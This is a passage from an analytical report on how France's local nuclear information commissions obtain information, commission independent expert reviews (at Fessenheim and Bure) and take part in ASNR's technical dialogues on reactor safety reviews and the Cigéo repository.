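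Most requests to the safety authority seem to be informal. Olivier Dubois, one of ASNR's five commissioners, told the commissions' conference on 9 December 2025 that the authority had received nearly 140 requests that year and had spoken at about a hundred commission meetings or events, according to the published record (ASNR, 2025). That is about three appearances per commission. ASNR, ANCCLI and the commissions also hold short, informal meetings every two months. These are the authority's own figures, and they don't measure whether its answers were satisfactory, but they suggest that a commission that wants an engineer at a meeting can usually get one.

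### Visiting the site

Since 2015 the chair has been able to request two kinds of visit. The operator must organise an ordinary visit on request, even if no event has occurred, to show members how the installation works. After an event at INES level 1 or above, the chair can also request a visit at which the operator explains what happened, how it corrected the problem and how it limited the effects.

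The operator must hold this second visit once normal safety conditions have returned. The wait is sensible, since visitors should not be in a plant while engineers are still dealing with a leak, but it means that members see the repair rather than the fault. The operator organises the visit, so it can choose the route and the speakers, and members rely on its account unless they have also read the inspectors' letter. The law sets no deadline for the visit.

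Only the chair can make the request. A quarter of the members can force a meeting but they can't force a visit, even after a serious event, so an unwilling chair can leave the commission outside the gate. On the other hand, a willing chair can get round the INES threshold. If an event at level 0 worries the members, the chair can ask for an ordinary visit and put questions about it on the way round. (Observing an inspection is a separate arrangement with the safety authority.)

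### Two questions from 2025

In the summer of 2025, an accident at Aglaé, the Louvre's particle accelerator in Paris, injured an employee. According to a participant at the December conference, ASNR rated the accident at level 3, two levels above the threshold for a commission's visit. The participant called it very serious and asked which body for public dialogue was responsible for it.

Dubois replied that ASNR had put a lot of information on its website as soon as the accident happened, had continued to update the public, and was following the matter through its Paris division. Pierre-Marie Abadie, ASNR's president, added that the installation didn't justify a commission. Under the 2006 law, an accelerator is an *installation nucléaire de base* only if it has characteristics set by decree, and Aglaé is outside the category. So the accident didn't trigger the notice to a commission or the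 right to a visit that a level 1 leak in a power station would have triggered.

Abadie has a point, because running a local commission for every laboratory and hospital that uses radiation would be hard. He also mentioned major incidents in medicine in the preceding months. But the commissions' rights depend on the legal category of the site, regardless of how severe an accident is. A worker at the Louvre, or a patient who receives too high a dose, therefore has to rely on ASNR's website for information.

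The other question was about a danger that does fall within the commissions' remit. French power stations have last-resort diesel generators, meant to supply electricity if everything else fails. Six months before the conference, another participant had emailed a history of these generators to Jean-Claude Delalonde, ANCCLI's president. The participant now said that the generators didn't meet what the safety authority and EDF had asked for. Yves Lheureux of ANCCLI answered that the federation had received the email and that several commissions had discussed the subject at their meetings. In the published record, nobody from ANCCLI or ASNR then says whether the claim is right.

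The claim may be wrong, and the commissions may have examined it properly elsewhere. Still, after six months the participant was asking in front of more than 160 people and got only an acknowledgement. ANCCLI doesn't run power stations, so no deadline applied to it. The participant could have made better use of the law by asking EDF for the generators' test results. EDF would have had eight days to inform the local commission, and the participant could have challenged a refusal.

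### Secrets, delays and unreadable files

According to ASN's annual report for 2023, operators and officials can withhold information if disclosing it would endanger national defence secrets, State security, public safety, the investigation and prevention of offences, or business secrets. Business secrets include manufacturing processes, economic and financial information, and commercial or industrial strategy. Almost none of the 2006 law applies to nuclear sites that serve national defence, which have separate rules.

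Some of this is hard to object to, since a plan showing where a small explosive would do the most damage shouldn't go to 62 people who are free to pass it on. But withholding information about security becomes awkward when security is what members are worried about. At the December conference, a participant asked how military and civilian authorities were working together to protect nuclear sites, given the state of the world. Dubois and Abadie both spoke afterwards, about staff, budgets and the Louvre, but the published record contains no answer to the question from either of them.

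Business secrecy is more open to abuse, because the operator and its suppliers benefit from defining it broadly. A supplier's forging method may be commercially valuable and also the reason a part is weak. An operator can also send a file with some passages blacked out, which looks more cooperative than a refusal but leaves the members to guess whether the missing text described a price or a defect. They can ask the safety authority, which has usually seen the whole file, but they cannot check its answer.

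Delay is a bigger problem than it might appear from the table. The eight-day rule is the only deadline set in days. For an incident, a document request or a visit, a commission has to argue about how long a wait is reasonable, and the reactor may be running again before it wins the argument. A full commission that meets twice a year may also not notice until November that a question it asked in May is still unanswered, if nobody follows up between meetings.

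Even a complete file that arrives on time may be of little use. A councillor who receives several hundred pages on the ageing of a reactor vessel needs somebody to point out the ten that matter. Most commissions have no full-time staff, so that person is often the operator's engineer or the authority's inspector. One participant at the commissions' national conference asked whether they could bring experts to their full or public meetings, and the record contains no reply. The law allows commissions to order expert studies, so presumably they can also invite the expert to present one, but the question suggests that some commissions are unsure of this.

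Christine Noiville, who chairs HCTISN, said at the same event that people who already know the field increasingly want to understand how the authorities reach their decisions. They can learn what the authority concluded from the published decision and its supporting file. They also want to know which arguments it rejected, and those may not be recorded in any document.

### After a refusal

If an operator refuses to hand over a document, the requester first turns to the *Commission d'accès aux documents administratifs* (CADA), the national body that gives opinions on access to official documents. The CADA dealt only with public authorities until 2006, when Parliament extended its remit to information held by nuclear operators. This is a significant change for a company like EDF, because a private firm can normally decide for itself what to show the public.

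CADA's opinions are not binding. If the operator ignores one, the dispute can go to the administrative court, which decides whether the operator may withhold the information. A judge can therefore test a claim of business secrecy that the local commission's members cannot test themselves. The process is slow, so it helps most with documents that will still matter in a year or two, such as a safety review or a series of discharge measurements.

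A commission can also take the matter to HCTISN, which can obtain documents and organise a debate between opposing experts. Its opinions are public, so an operator that refuses without a good reason risks some embarrassment before members of Parliament and the rest of the industry. But the same secrecy rules apply to HCTISN's requests, and it can't compel disclosure either. Finally, the commission can refer the matter to the safety authority or the ministers.

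It is unclear whether any commission has pursued a refusal as far as CADA or the courts. Such cases are probably rare. Most commissions have no legal personality, so they would probably need the *département* council or one of their members to sue in their place. A referral to HCTISN needs the chair's support. Members will also meet the same operator at the next session, which makes raising the matter informally more attractive than suing.

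The associations may be better placed to fight. A speaker from France Nature Environnement, a national federation of environmental groups, told the December conference that it defended dialogue with civil society in court when necessary. Any member of a commission can also use the public's right of access in their own name, without a vote or the chair's permission. The operator must then notify the whole commission within eight days. This is probably the most practical route in the code for a minority that can't win a vote, because the member gets either an answer or a refusal they can challenge, and the other members find out either way.

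### When somebody wants to build a new reactor

These rights suit an existing plant better than a planned one. In February 2023, MPs were considering a government bill to speed up the construction of new reactors next to existing nuclear sites. Decodts (2023), in *Amendement n° CD154*, pointed out that nobody had to inform the existing site's commission before the operator applied for permission to create a new reactor, because a new reactor is legally a separate installation and not a modification of its neighbour.

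Decodts, the sustainable development committee's rapporteur on the bill, proposed adding a sentence requiring the company to inform the local commission when it applied for environmental authorisation. That application comes at the start of the procedure that leads to building work, so the commission would be involved before the main application.

The existing rules do give the area some notice. Under the 2019 decree, a prefect who receives an application to create a nuclear installation must inform the president of the *département* council. The president also receives the proposed boundary and, where relevant, a list of the communes that the emergency plan would cover, and then decides whether to set up a commission or extend the remit of one nearby. Because the president appoints the commission and often chairs it, its members would probably hear about the application. But the notice comes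 at a later stage, and it goes to a politician who has no express duty to pass it on to them.

The sustainable development committee adopted the amendment, but it was only giving an opinion on the bill. Decodts therefore tabled the same sentence again in the economic affairs committee, which was in charge of the bill. On 4 May 2023, a joint committee of the two chambers agreed on a common text, which is the version in the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi relatif à l’accélération des procédures liées à la construction* (2023). The February vote does not prove that the duty became law, and the final act still needs to be checked for the sentence.

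The commissions have since had other sources of information about the new programme. Noiville announced that HCTISN and ANCCLI would hold an online seminar on 26 January 2026 about the EPR2, the new EDF reactor design planned for Penly and Gravelines. The seminar is useful, and possibly clearer than a formal notice, but the organisers choose its date and content, and a commission couldn't go to court if they cancelled it.

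### What other countries' bodies can demand

Delalonde told the December 2025 conference that a year earlier ANCCLI had called France the only country in the world with such a legal framework for dialogue about nuclear power. Only France has this exact arrangement, but other countries have also put local oversight into law. Sweden's Act on Nuclear Activities of 1984 provides for local safety boards at the main nuclear plants. On request, the operator must give a board the available facts, let it see documents and allow it into the installation. The Swedish right of entry doesn't depend on an event reaching a particular level on a scale.

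Britain relies much more on goodwill. At sites owned by the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for cleaning up the country's older nuclear facilities, site stakeholder groups include councillors, residents and others. The operator and the regulators report to them at regular meetings, but no statute gives the groups a right to those reports or to a visit after an incident. Like anybody else, a member who wants a particular document can make a freedom of information request to a public authority.

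A British group with a cooperative operator may well learn more in a year than a French commission that meets twice and asks for nothing. The statutory right matters when relations turn bad, because a French operator must still send incident notices. The French commissions themselves had only a prime minister's promise of information, made in a 1981 circular, for 25 years before they got a right they could enforce.

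Delalonde also announced that Poland had drawn on the French model and written bodies close to the commissions into its law, ahead of its first nuclear power stations. ANCCLI had learned of this during exchanges in Gdańsk. He had hoped for something similar since October 2006, when French, English, Romanian and Spanish participants signed a declaration in Dunkirk that was meant to lead to a European association of commissions. But his speech didn't name the Polish law or describe what the new bodies may demand, so his statement should be treated as a report from an interested party until somebody compares the Polish text with the French one. That comparison should check whether the Polish law obliges the operator to hand over documents. Without that obligation, the Polish bodies would be closer to the British groups than to the French commissions.

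## Commissioning independent studies

The 2006 law allows commissions to check what the operator tells them by ordering expert studies, including epidemiological ones, and by having a laboratory measure what the site releases into the environment. They don't need permission from the operator or the safety authority. But anyone studying a reactor needs the operator's files, and many commissions would struggle to pay for a serious study on their own. Delalonde told the Assemblée nationale inquiry in 2018 that even a modest study cost at least €3,000 to €5,000.

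### From the vote to the contract

Once the chair has proposed a study and the commission or its bureau has approved it, few rules apply to what happens next. Article R. 125-66 of the environment code, which the Ministère de la Transition écologique et solidaire wrote into the 2019 decree, contains no rule on choosing the expert, sets no deadline for the report, and doesn't require the operator or the authority to reply. The commission decides how the public sees the results, so one might post the whole report online while another keeps a copy at the council's offices.

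In practice, a large study involves several more steps. The CLIS de Fessenheim's slides, *Mise en œuvre de la visite décennale 3 de la centrale nucléaire*, describe them for a review that began in 2008. One of the commission's expert members listed possible topics. With ASN's help, the bureau chose the reactor vessel, the primary circuit, the steam generators, the reactor building, the fuel and the causes of past incidents. It published a call for tenders in September 2008. Three organisations asked for the documents, but only the Groupement de scientifiques pour l'information sur l'énergie nucléaire (GSIEN), a French group of scientists, made an offer. It won the contract for €38,500.

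The Haut-Rhin *département*, ASN, EDF's power station and GSIEN then signed an agreement. It covered the topics to be studied, ASN's payment of half the fee, how the experts would deal with everyone else, and confidentiality. EDF's signature was probably the most valuable, since the experts could do little without the company's files.

The confidentiality clause also helped the commission, because GSIEN understood it to cover EDF's documents but not the experts' opinions of them. An expert could therefore read and publish a judgement on a file that the members might never see. The members would then have to trust the expert's account of its contents.

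### Three reviews of one reactor

Every ten years EDF shuts down each reactor for a long inspection, the *visite décennale*, which supplies part of the evidence for the periodic safety review. The Fessenheim commission had outside experts follow the first three ten-year inspections of reactor 1.

| Inspection | Experts | Fee | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1989–90 | Seven, from France, Germany and Belgium | €43,000 | The *département* |
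| Second, 1999–2000 | GSIEN | €40,000 | The *département* and ASN, half each |
| Third, 2009–10 | GSIEN, with an expert from ANCCLI | €38,500 | The *département* and ASN, half each |

The fee fell slightly each time, even before adjusting for inflation. Split among GSIEN's four authors, the last fee came to less than €10,000 each for a report of more than 100 pages, so the commission was relying on some goodwill.

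According to *Historique des Visites Décennales du CNPE de FESSENHEIM* (Sené, 2016), the group the council chose for the first review included two specialists from an ecological institute in Darmstadt, a Belgian with a post at the nuclear research centre in Mol, and a consultant from the independent laboratory CRIIRAD. Slides from an IRSN seminar record that the group identified several weak points, including the danger from hydrogen, which can build up and explode during an accident. GSIEN later wrote that the group's conclusions had led to extra checks and improved safety. GSIEN was not a neutral judge, because its member Raymond Sené had been one of the experts.

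The evidence of an effect is better for the second review. GSIEN concluded that nobody had yet settled whether the reactor vessel would withstand irradiation beyond 30 years. According to the CLIS de Fessenheim, ASN then asked EDF for clarifications and further checks on the problems GSIEN had raised. Each time the experts requested files from EDF, the confidentiality clause came up again, although they had already accepted it. They finished their report without the part of the vessel file that dealt with Fessenheim.

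*Rapport sur la visite décennale n°3 du réacteur 1* (Brom, Gary and colleagues, 2010) covers the third inspection, which lasted from October 2009 to March 2010. The vessel was again a central subject. Neutrons from the fuel slowly make its steel brittle, raising the temperature below which the steel might crack instead of bending. EDF tracks this by placing capsules of sample steel inside the vessel, where they age faster than the wall, and later removing them for testing.

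Tests on a capsule that EDF removed in 2005 put the critical temperature after 40 years of operation at 27°C for one section of the wall and 63°C for the weld. EDF's formula had predicted 58°C and 85°C, so its predictions looked cautious. But EDF hadn't told the experts the uncertainty in the measured values, which they estimated at about 30°C either way, or even more. Adding 30°C gives 57°C for the wall, just under EDF's prediction, and 93°C for the weld, above the prediction. The experts also wanted EDF to state the vessel's remaining life as the dose of neutrons it could still absorb, because a figure in years depends on how EDF runs the reactor.

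GSIEN disagreed with EDF more openly about sampling. Pipes and cables pass through the wall of the reactor building at 167 places, and EDF had decided to check the welds at about a quarter of these on each of four reactors, choosing a different quarter each time. It found nothing wrong with the 40 it examined at Fessenheim and concluded that it didn't need to extend the checks to its other reactors. GSIEN rejected this conclusion and asked why EDF hadn't examined the same quarter everywhere. A councillor with no engineering training could understand that question and put it to EDF at the next meeting.

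The experts also analysed more than 240 incidents since the second inspection. They thought EDF was replacing defective equipment properly, but they saw a definite decline in safety culture that they couldn't explain. They feared this decline might eventually weaken the site's response to a crisis. Reactor 1 also had far more significant events than the national average. A site may have a high rate partly because it declares its faults more readily. The experts regretted having studied only one of the two reactors, because comparing them would have helped.

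### A review that found little new

Much of the third review confirmed what EDF or the official experts already knew. The vessel had the same flaws as ten years earlier, and they had not grown. One open question was whether the concrete base under the reactor would hold if molten fuel broke through the vessel. But IRSN had already concluded that EDF should thicken the base, so the commission could hardly take credit if EDF did. The earthquake risk had already been an open question ten years earlier. Overall, the reviewers found nothing alarming, although they wanted much better maintenance and training.

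This was still of some use to the commission, because residents who didn't believe EDF could now hear from outsiders that the flaws in the vessel were stable. But GSIEN had relied on the results of EDF's inspection rather than inspecting the vessel itself, so its conclusion could be no more reliable than those results.

The timing was also poor. GSIEN reported three months before EDF planned to finish its file on the reactor's fitness for continued operation. The file was due in September 2010, and ASN was due to decide early in 2011. Brom and colleagues warned that their opinion covered only the inspection and would not fully inform the commission, and they asked to see EDF's file when it was ready.

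GSIEN had warned after the second inspection that a quick look every ten years was a rather illusory way to judge a reactor's safety. It wanted experts with no ties to the authority, EDF or the manufacturers to follow the reactor continuously for the commission. Ten years later the commission ordered another single review, which again relied on a few meetings and visits. The question no longer arises at this site, which EDF was preparing to dismantle when the CLIS de Fessenheim published *Préparation au démantèlement et bilan 2024* (2025).

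### The Bure committee hires an American institute

The committee attached to Andra's underground laboratory at Bure was more ambitious. It comes under separate legislation on radioactive waste, but its membership and role are similar to a commission's. *Local independent expertise as a mechanism of influence on national policy processes* (Baudé and Hériard Dubreuil, 2005) reconstructs the committee's first big study from minutes, press articles and a seminar with the people involved.

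Andra was studying whether the clay at Bure could hold the most dangerous waste, and Parliament was due to legislate on the results in 2006. In September 2001, a member of the committee's bureau asked for an independent assessment. The member also led an association of local politicians opposed to the laboratory. The committee's working group later drew up the specifications. The group wanted to know whether Andra's research was rigorous and complete enough to support a decision, and what was missing from it.

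Only the US-based Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER) answered the call for tenders in 2003. The committee approved it unanimously in May, and IEER's *The French High-Level Waste Repository Program* (2011) lists a press notice of its selection dated 10 June. The committee then discovered that it couldn't sign the contract because it had no legal personality. The public body that held its funds had to start the tender again, which delayed the study by six months. IEER was again the only bidder.

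Most commissions would have the same difficulty. At Fessenheim, the *département* was a party to the agreement from the start.

*Évaluation du programme de recherche de l'ANDRA concernant le site de Bure* (Makhijani, 2005) lists a team of nine, who judged the programme mainly against the data that the French safety rule for deep disposal required. IEER had asked Andra for a contact in each of the study's seven technical fields, but Andra named one person for all of them, and every exchange went through the committee. IEER blamed this arrangement when it asked for three more months. After IEER sent Andra a written list of questions in July 2004, the documents came quickly.

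The committee also sent the draft for checking to Andra, IRSN, the regional industry and environment directorate, and two outside experts it had chosen jointly with IEER. This was a sensible precaution, because a commission of non-specialists can't easily tell whether its expert has made a mistake.

In January 2005, more than three years after the first request, IEER told the committee that it was too early to judge whether a repository at Bure was feasible. It thought some of Andra's techniques were state of the art, but it found gaps elsewhere and said the programme was not open enough for an outsider to assess many aspects of it in the time allowed. The committee sent a summary, with members' reactions, to households across the two *départements* around the site. Its bureau also adopted a motion asking Parliament not to authorise a repository in 2006, although the full committee still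 had to vote on the motion.

Andra accepted much of the criticism. At the seminar in April 2005, it said that most of the recommendations were relevant and that about two-thirds were already in its work programme. Andra may have planned some of this work before IEER recommended it, so the figure doesn't show how much influence IEER had.

Christian Bataille and Claude Birraux, two MPs assessing waste research for Parliament, cited IEER's main conclusions in their report of March 2005. They also thought that the experiments at Bure would not have run long enough by the end of the year, and suggested continuing them for five more years. This agreed with IEER, but a fatal accident had stopped work at the site for nine months, so it was obvious that Andra was short of time.

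The same MPs questioned IEER's competence, writing that its real specialism was plutonium and proliferation, and objected to the contract's price and to the tender. They also wrote that the committee had for too long given a voice only to the laboratory's opponents, and that the authorities should make sure it kept to its mission. But the committee, whose 93 members included Andra and the State, had chosen IEER unanimously, and nobody else had wanted the job. Bataille also had a personal stake, since the 1991 law behind the research is commonly known as the Bataille law.

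### A second opinion with mistakes in it

The committee hired IEER again in 2010. By then Andra had chosen an area of 30 square kilometres for detailed exploration, and the committee asked whether Andra's research was advanced enough to justify the choice. In *Critical Review of Andra's Program of Research Conducted in the Underground Laboratory*, Daemen, Danko and colleagues (2011) praised the laboratory's work as outstanding. Their most serious concern was that Andra was too optimistic in predicting how a repository would behave.

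Andra assumed, for example, that radioactive substances would spread through the clay only by diffusion, the slow movement of molecules from areas of higher concentration to areas of lower concentration. IEER thought that flowing water might also carry some of them. IEER's own simplified calculation gave possible maximum doses that varied by a factor of 100,000, while Andra's varied by about a factor of ten. IEER also found that Andra had left out some measurements in a way that biased the averages.

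IEER presented these findings on 14 February 2011 and sent Andra questions the next day. Andra replied in writing within two weeks. IEER learned from the replies that Andra had used the right method, borehole data, to conclude that tiny cracks in the rock were plugged, that it had used the standard earthquake catalogues, and that a fault that worried IEER ran well below the clay. IEER then changed two of its findings, made smaller edits on three other points, and left the rest essentially unchanged.

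These mistakes show why a commission should send the draft to the operator before it announces the results. Residents who heard the February presentation may never have read the March corrections. The mistakes don't discredit the report, because IEER had warned that Andra often stated conclusions without citing the underlying data, so an apparent gap might only be a document IEER hadn't found.

IEER called the project's timetable "far too rushed", and the schedule has since slipped. As of 2011, Andra was due to start burying waste in 2025, but a recent record of the Assemblée nationale puts the partial start of operations at around 2050. The delay supports IEER's view of the timetable but doesn't prove that its technical objections were right, because large projects run late for many reasons.

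### What lay members can do with an expert's report

The members of a commission can decide what an expert examines, even if they can't check a calculation of how steel becomes brittle. The Fessenheim commission asked about the human and organisational causes of incidents as well as the condition of the equipment, and GSIEN's most worrying finding came from its work on those causes. At Bure, a committee of councillors, farmers and trade unionists could not settle whether clay would contain waste for a million years, but it asked whether the research was ready and got an answer it could take to Parliament.

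A study also gives members specific objections to raise. EDF can answer a general worry about an old reactor with general reassurance, but it would find it harder to avoid explaining why it checked only 40 welds, especially at a public meeting. The law doesn't require a reply, but Andra's 2011 answers suggest that an operator may prefer to reply rather than leave a critical report unanswered. IEER asked the committee to publish those answers beside its report so that readers could compare them.

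The commission still has to agree how to present the results. At Bure, members argued at length about how to report their different reactions in the leaflet. A summary that every member can sign may leave out the sharpest criticism, but one written by a single faction invites the charge that Bataille and Birraux made.

### Few experts, and not many of them neutral

IEER was the only bidder in both rounds at Bure, and GSIEN was the only bidder at Fessenheim in 2008. The Bure committee had insisted on an organisation with no ties to French operators, and its members told the seminar in 2005 how hard it was to find one. Most people who understand a reactor have worked for EDF, a supplier or the State. With only one bid, a commission can't compare prices or methods, and it may have to accept the expert's existing opinions.

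ASN recognised the problem in its annual report for 2015 and argued that France needed a more diverse range of nuclear experts, so that commissions could, when necessary, consult people who didn't work for the operator or ASN. It also encouraged operators to give commissions early access to the files they would have to give an opinion on. ASN took this position even though the new experts might well criticise its own decisions. But the grant it paid the commissions was too small to create much of a market for independent expertise.

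ANCCLI offers a partial remedy through its scientific committee. The CLIS de Fessenheim (2021) recorded that the federation could call on about fifteen recognised experts, including academics and researchers. The commission kept one of its expert seats for them, and ANCCLI was to send a different expert to each meeting, depending on the agenda. This costs much less than a study and suits a commission that needs a file explained. But fifteen people can't examine every reactor in France, and an adviser who attends one meeting has no time to go through a safety case.

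The authority also offers its own experts, as it did in discussions with ANCCLI and the Bure committee on Cigéo's safety (ASNR, 2025). However good these experts are, they can't give a second opinion on their employer's work.

With so few specialists, the same people keep returning. Four of the six people who wrote IEER's second report had also worked on the first. In 2021 the Fessenheim commission thanked Monique Sené of GSIEN for many years of expert help. She had signed the 2008 agreement for GSIEN and co-written its 2010 report. Experience of a site makes experts quicker and harder to mislead, but they may also keep defending objections they raised ten years earlier.

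Both groups judged parts of the industry's work favourably, which helps answer critics who fairly ask whether such experts ever would. GSIEN wrote that EDF rigorously followed the rules on the vessel and that its predictions seemed to err on the safe side. IEER admired Andra's laboratory and thought its criteria for choosing the area were sound. Such findings are persuasive because people would expect these groups to be critical. A commission could also follow the 1989 review and appoint people with different affiliations to one team, if it could find enough of them.

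### The operator's data

Independent experts still depend on the operator for most of what they know about a plant. GSIEN generally had no trouble getting documents on questions common to many reactors, but for problems specific to Fessenheim, it received documents only if it already knew of the problem and asked. It admitted that during the first two reviews it could miss important matters that EDF hadn't mentioned. Before the 2010 report, EDF had not sent the yearly inventories of radioactive waste that GSIEN had requested.

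GSIEN was experienced enough to get round part of this by using documents that other bodies had published. It drew questions from ASN's follow-up letters that the power station hadn't raised, and used Andra's national inventory to fill some of the gap on waste.

Delalonde told the 2018 inquiry that commissions that could afford experts also appealed to CADA when operators refused them documents, and obtained what they had asked for. He gave no example, but the link between money and access is plausible because a commission needs an expert to tell it which documents to request.

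### Measurements and health studies

Environmental measurements depend much less on the operator. A laboratory such as ACRO, or CRIIRAD in the Drôme, can collect river sediment, grass or milk outside the fence and analyse it without any documents from the operator. The results are also easier for commission members to use than an engineering review, since they can compare this year's figure with last year's. Measurements can reveal a discharge, but not a crack in a pipe that hasn't leaked yet. Commissions also can't easily share the results because, as Delalonde pointed out, a soil test at Golfech doesn't help people living near the Blayais power station.

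Health studies are much harder, even though many residents probably worry most about illness. Suppose 10,000 children live near a site and a disease strikes five children in 100,000 each year, roughly the French rate for childhood leukaemia. The commission should expect five cases in ten years. Finding ten would appear to double the rate, but chance alone would produce ten or more about 3% of the time. With 35 commissions each running the same study, about one would probably find such a cluster even if no site harmed anybody.

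The study could also miss a real increase in risk. If the site doubled the risk, the study would still find fewer than ten cases nearly half the time, and the operator could present that result as reassuring. Combining data from many sites would help, and ANCCLI or a national health agency is better placed to do that than one commission. Even then, a higher rate near the sites wouldn't show what caused it.

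Opinion surveys are cheaper. ANCCLI paid for one in 2014 and found that people who lived closer to a nuclear power station worried more about the consequences of an accident. Those within 10 kilometres wanted to be 340 kilometres away if an accident happened. A commission could use results like these to plan its public meetings, but they don't measure how safe the plant is.

### How many commissions order studies

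Nobody appears to publish a count of the independent studies that local commissions order. Delalonde gave MPs figures for budgets, project officers and meetings at Gravelines, but none for studies. The well-documented cases come from Fessenheim, which had France's oldest commission, and from Bure, whose committee had a scientific secretary and separate funding, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary commission does.

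Large reviews are probably rare, given the commissions' budgets. GSIEN's third review cost more than the Gravelines commission's entire 2018 budget. Even with ASN paying half, the poorest commissions, with €5,000 a year, would need almost four years' money for their share. Commissions can afford small sets of measurements, which may be fairly common.

Counting the studies that commissions order would not be difficult. Each commission publishes an annual report and must send the prefect and the safety authority (ASNR) its planned programme, its budget and an account of its spending, all of which are public. ASNR already receives most of the information for all 35 commissions, so it could publish a yearly list of the studies, with the price of each and the operator's reply.

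## Taking part in the authority's technical reviews and inspections

Few commissions can pay for reviews like those at Fessenheim and Bure. A cheaper option is to take part in a technical dialogue. While the authority's experts are still examining a safety file, they go through it with members of commissions and associations, who can question them before the authority decides. The law doesn't require this. *Feuille de route dialogue avec la société* (2026), ASNR's roadmap for its work with the public, describes the authority's dialogue with civil society as voluntary and beyond its legal duties.

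ASNR also states in the roadmap that it alone remains responsible for the decision, and that dialogue doesn't mean sharing it. Participants may persuade the experts to examine something new, but they have no vote on whether a reactor keeps running.

### How a technical dialogue works

ASNR chooses which files to open to dialogue, based on how much a file interests the public, how far the examination has got and what kind of procedure applies. A commission can ask for a dialogue but has no right to one. For the third review of EDF's 1,450-megawatt reactors, ASNR saw no need for a new national dialogue, because people had already discussed similar subjects at length for the older designs. The two commissions concerned, at Chooz and Civaux, can still ask for local discussions.

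Outsiders can enter at several points, although a file needn't go through all of them.

| Stage | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| The authority drafts its request to the experts | Comment on the draft |
| The experts assess the file | Discuss it with them, usually in workshops or online |
| The standing expert groups meet | Observe, if they are among the few people admitted |
| The authority publishes a draft decision | Comment in a consultation |
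| The authority has decided | Hear what it did with their comments |

The request to the experts probably deserves more attention than it gets. It defines what they will study, so a commission that wants them to consider a drought should say so before they start work on the pumps. The standing groups, which are panels of specialists who advise ASNR, come in later. Under ASNR's rules for them (ASNR, 2026), members speak in a personal capacity and the authority publishes their opinions.

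ASNR expects a technical dialogue to bring together officials, operators, elected representatives, associations and unions. Its roadmap gives participants no special right to read the operator's file, so the usual secrecy rules still apply. They mainly gain an explanation of the documents and a chance to question the experts about them. In October 2024, for instance, the commissions' federation, ANCCLI, held two webinars with the authority on the fifth review of the 900-megawatt reactors. Participants discussed EDF's proposals, IRSN's assessment of them and the authority's draft position. Several groups then used what they had learned in their comments to the public consultation, which ran that October and November.

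The authority has also committed to principles for these meetings. Its staff should point out uncertainties, gaps in knowledge and controversies. At the start, they should agree with participants how they will take part and how ASNR will report the results. ASNR also promises enough money and staff for each dialogue, including help with participants' costs. It is hard for an engineer to tell councillors what nobody knows about a reactor, and a commission could reasonably judge a meeting by whether that happens.

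ASNR commits to explaining how public participation influenced its work and decisions. In March 2025, after the consultation on the fifth review, it met ANCCLI to go through what it had done with the federation's detailed opinion. A meeting is better than a published summary because participants can object if they think the authority has misunderstood them.

For current events that don't belong to any big file, ASNR holds a smaller meeting called REVES, where a limited number of independent experts, association members and commission representatives talk directly with ASNR's engineers and inspectors. A steering committee from both sides picks the subjects, which gives outsiders more control over the agenda than they have over the choice of files for a full dialogue.

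### The fourth reviews

Discussions about the fourth periodic reviews of the 900- and 1,300-megawatt reactors began in 2014. EDF built each type to a largely standard design, so the review starts with a generic phase on problems that all reactors of a type share. Each reactor then has its own review. The generic phase helps commissions with little money, because seven of them can discuss the 1,300-megawatt design together. However, a local concern may have to wait for the reactor's own review.

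In October 2017, HCTISN decided to add a public consultation on the generic phase for the 900-megawatt reactors. The consultation covered 32 reactors at eight sites. HCTISN's *Avis n° 12 et recommandations du Haut comité* (2019), which followed, describes it as unprecedented.

The sequence for the 1,300-megawatt reactors is easier to follow. According to ASNR's record of the commissions' December 2025 conference, Commissioner Olivier Dubois said that ASN and IRSN had started a technical dialogue at the end of 2022. HCTISN ran a public consultation from January to September 2024, with EDF and the commissions taking part. ASNR presented its draft decision on 16 May 2025, received a detailed contribution from ANCCLI and settled the conditions for continued operation in early July. Participants therefore had more than two years with the file before they saw a draft, but the authority settled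 its position only about seven weeks after presenting it.

According to ASNR, civil society named climate change as a major interest during the fourth review of the 1,300-megawatt reactors, and again when the authority was setting the direction of the fifth review of the 900-megawatt reactors. ASNR recognises a need to discuss climate scenarios that extend beyond the ten years a review covers. It also wants to discuss what might happen if there isn't enough water for all users, including the reactors.

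Dubois said climate change would be one of two major themes in the fifth review of the 900-megawatt reactors, and ASNR has also included it in its study of operation beyond 60 years. In 2027, the authority plans to share what it knows about the subject and open a dialogue on adapting the reactors. It will take a position on the fifth review in 2028.

The next review therefore included the question about rivers and heatwaves that was raised during the fourth. ASNR doesn't attribute any particular condition in its July 2025 decision to that question, and given recent heatwaves, it might have chosen the theme without any dialogue. The participants' point about the time horizon was more distinctive. If a reactor is likely to run for another twenty years, a commission has good reason to want more than a ten-year forecast.

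A question about health had a weaker result. During the consultation on the 1,300-megawatt reactors, people again asked about the health of workers and nearby residents. ASNR proposed two webinars, one in 2026 on the population's exposure to radiation and another in 2027 on Inworks, a study of low doses among nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Both are relevant, but parents can't learn from an average exposure figure or a study of workers whether more children are ill near their power station.

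The dialogue on the fourth reviews is still under way. The long inspections of individual reactors will continue until 2034, so a member who joined a commission in 2014 could spend twenty years on this one round of reviews. Commissions can ask ASNR for local discussions during and after its examination of each reactor.

### Three years on Cigéo

There have been two dialogues on Cigéo, Andra's deep repository project at Bure. The authority's experts held the first in 2016 and 2017, on the project's safety options, an early outline of how Andra meant to keep the waste contained. The second, from 2023 to 2025, covered Andra's application to create the repository.

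ANCCLI and the Bure committee organised it with the authority. About forty people took part regularly. The meetings followed the three parts of the technical examination, so participants could discuss each part while the experts were working on it. Everybody reviewed the results at plenary meetings on 30 September and 1 October 2025. ASNR also consulted on its draft opinion and held a meeting on it with civil society. It finished the opinion in late November and presented it to Parliament in December.

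The most concrete result was a new scenario in which people abandon the site. Participants and experts developed it together to test whether the repository would still be robust, and Andra is now studying it. Residents could hardly have obtained such a study through their right to information, which doesn't extend to new calculations. A commission could have paid an outside expert to examine the scenario, but Andra has the data and the models, and it needs the authorisation.

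It isn't clear yet how much difference the scenario will make. ASNR calls it a notable advance, but its roadmap gives no result or date for one. The authority planned to publish a table in 2026 to track the commitments Andra made during the examination. Participants will be able to see whether Andra finishes the work if the table includes the scenario, and they should ask why if it doesn't.

ASNR also reports that it "integrated" around 400 contributions from civil society. That is about ten for each regular participant, which suggests they did much more than listen. But ASNR doesn't say how many contributions led the experts to change their analysis and how many they only noted and replied to. A list of the contributions, with a line on what the experts did about each, would be far more informative than the total. The authority planned to do something close to this in 2026 by highlighting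 on its website the safety issues that civil society had raised.

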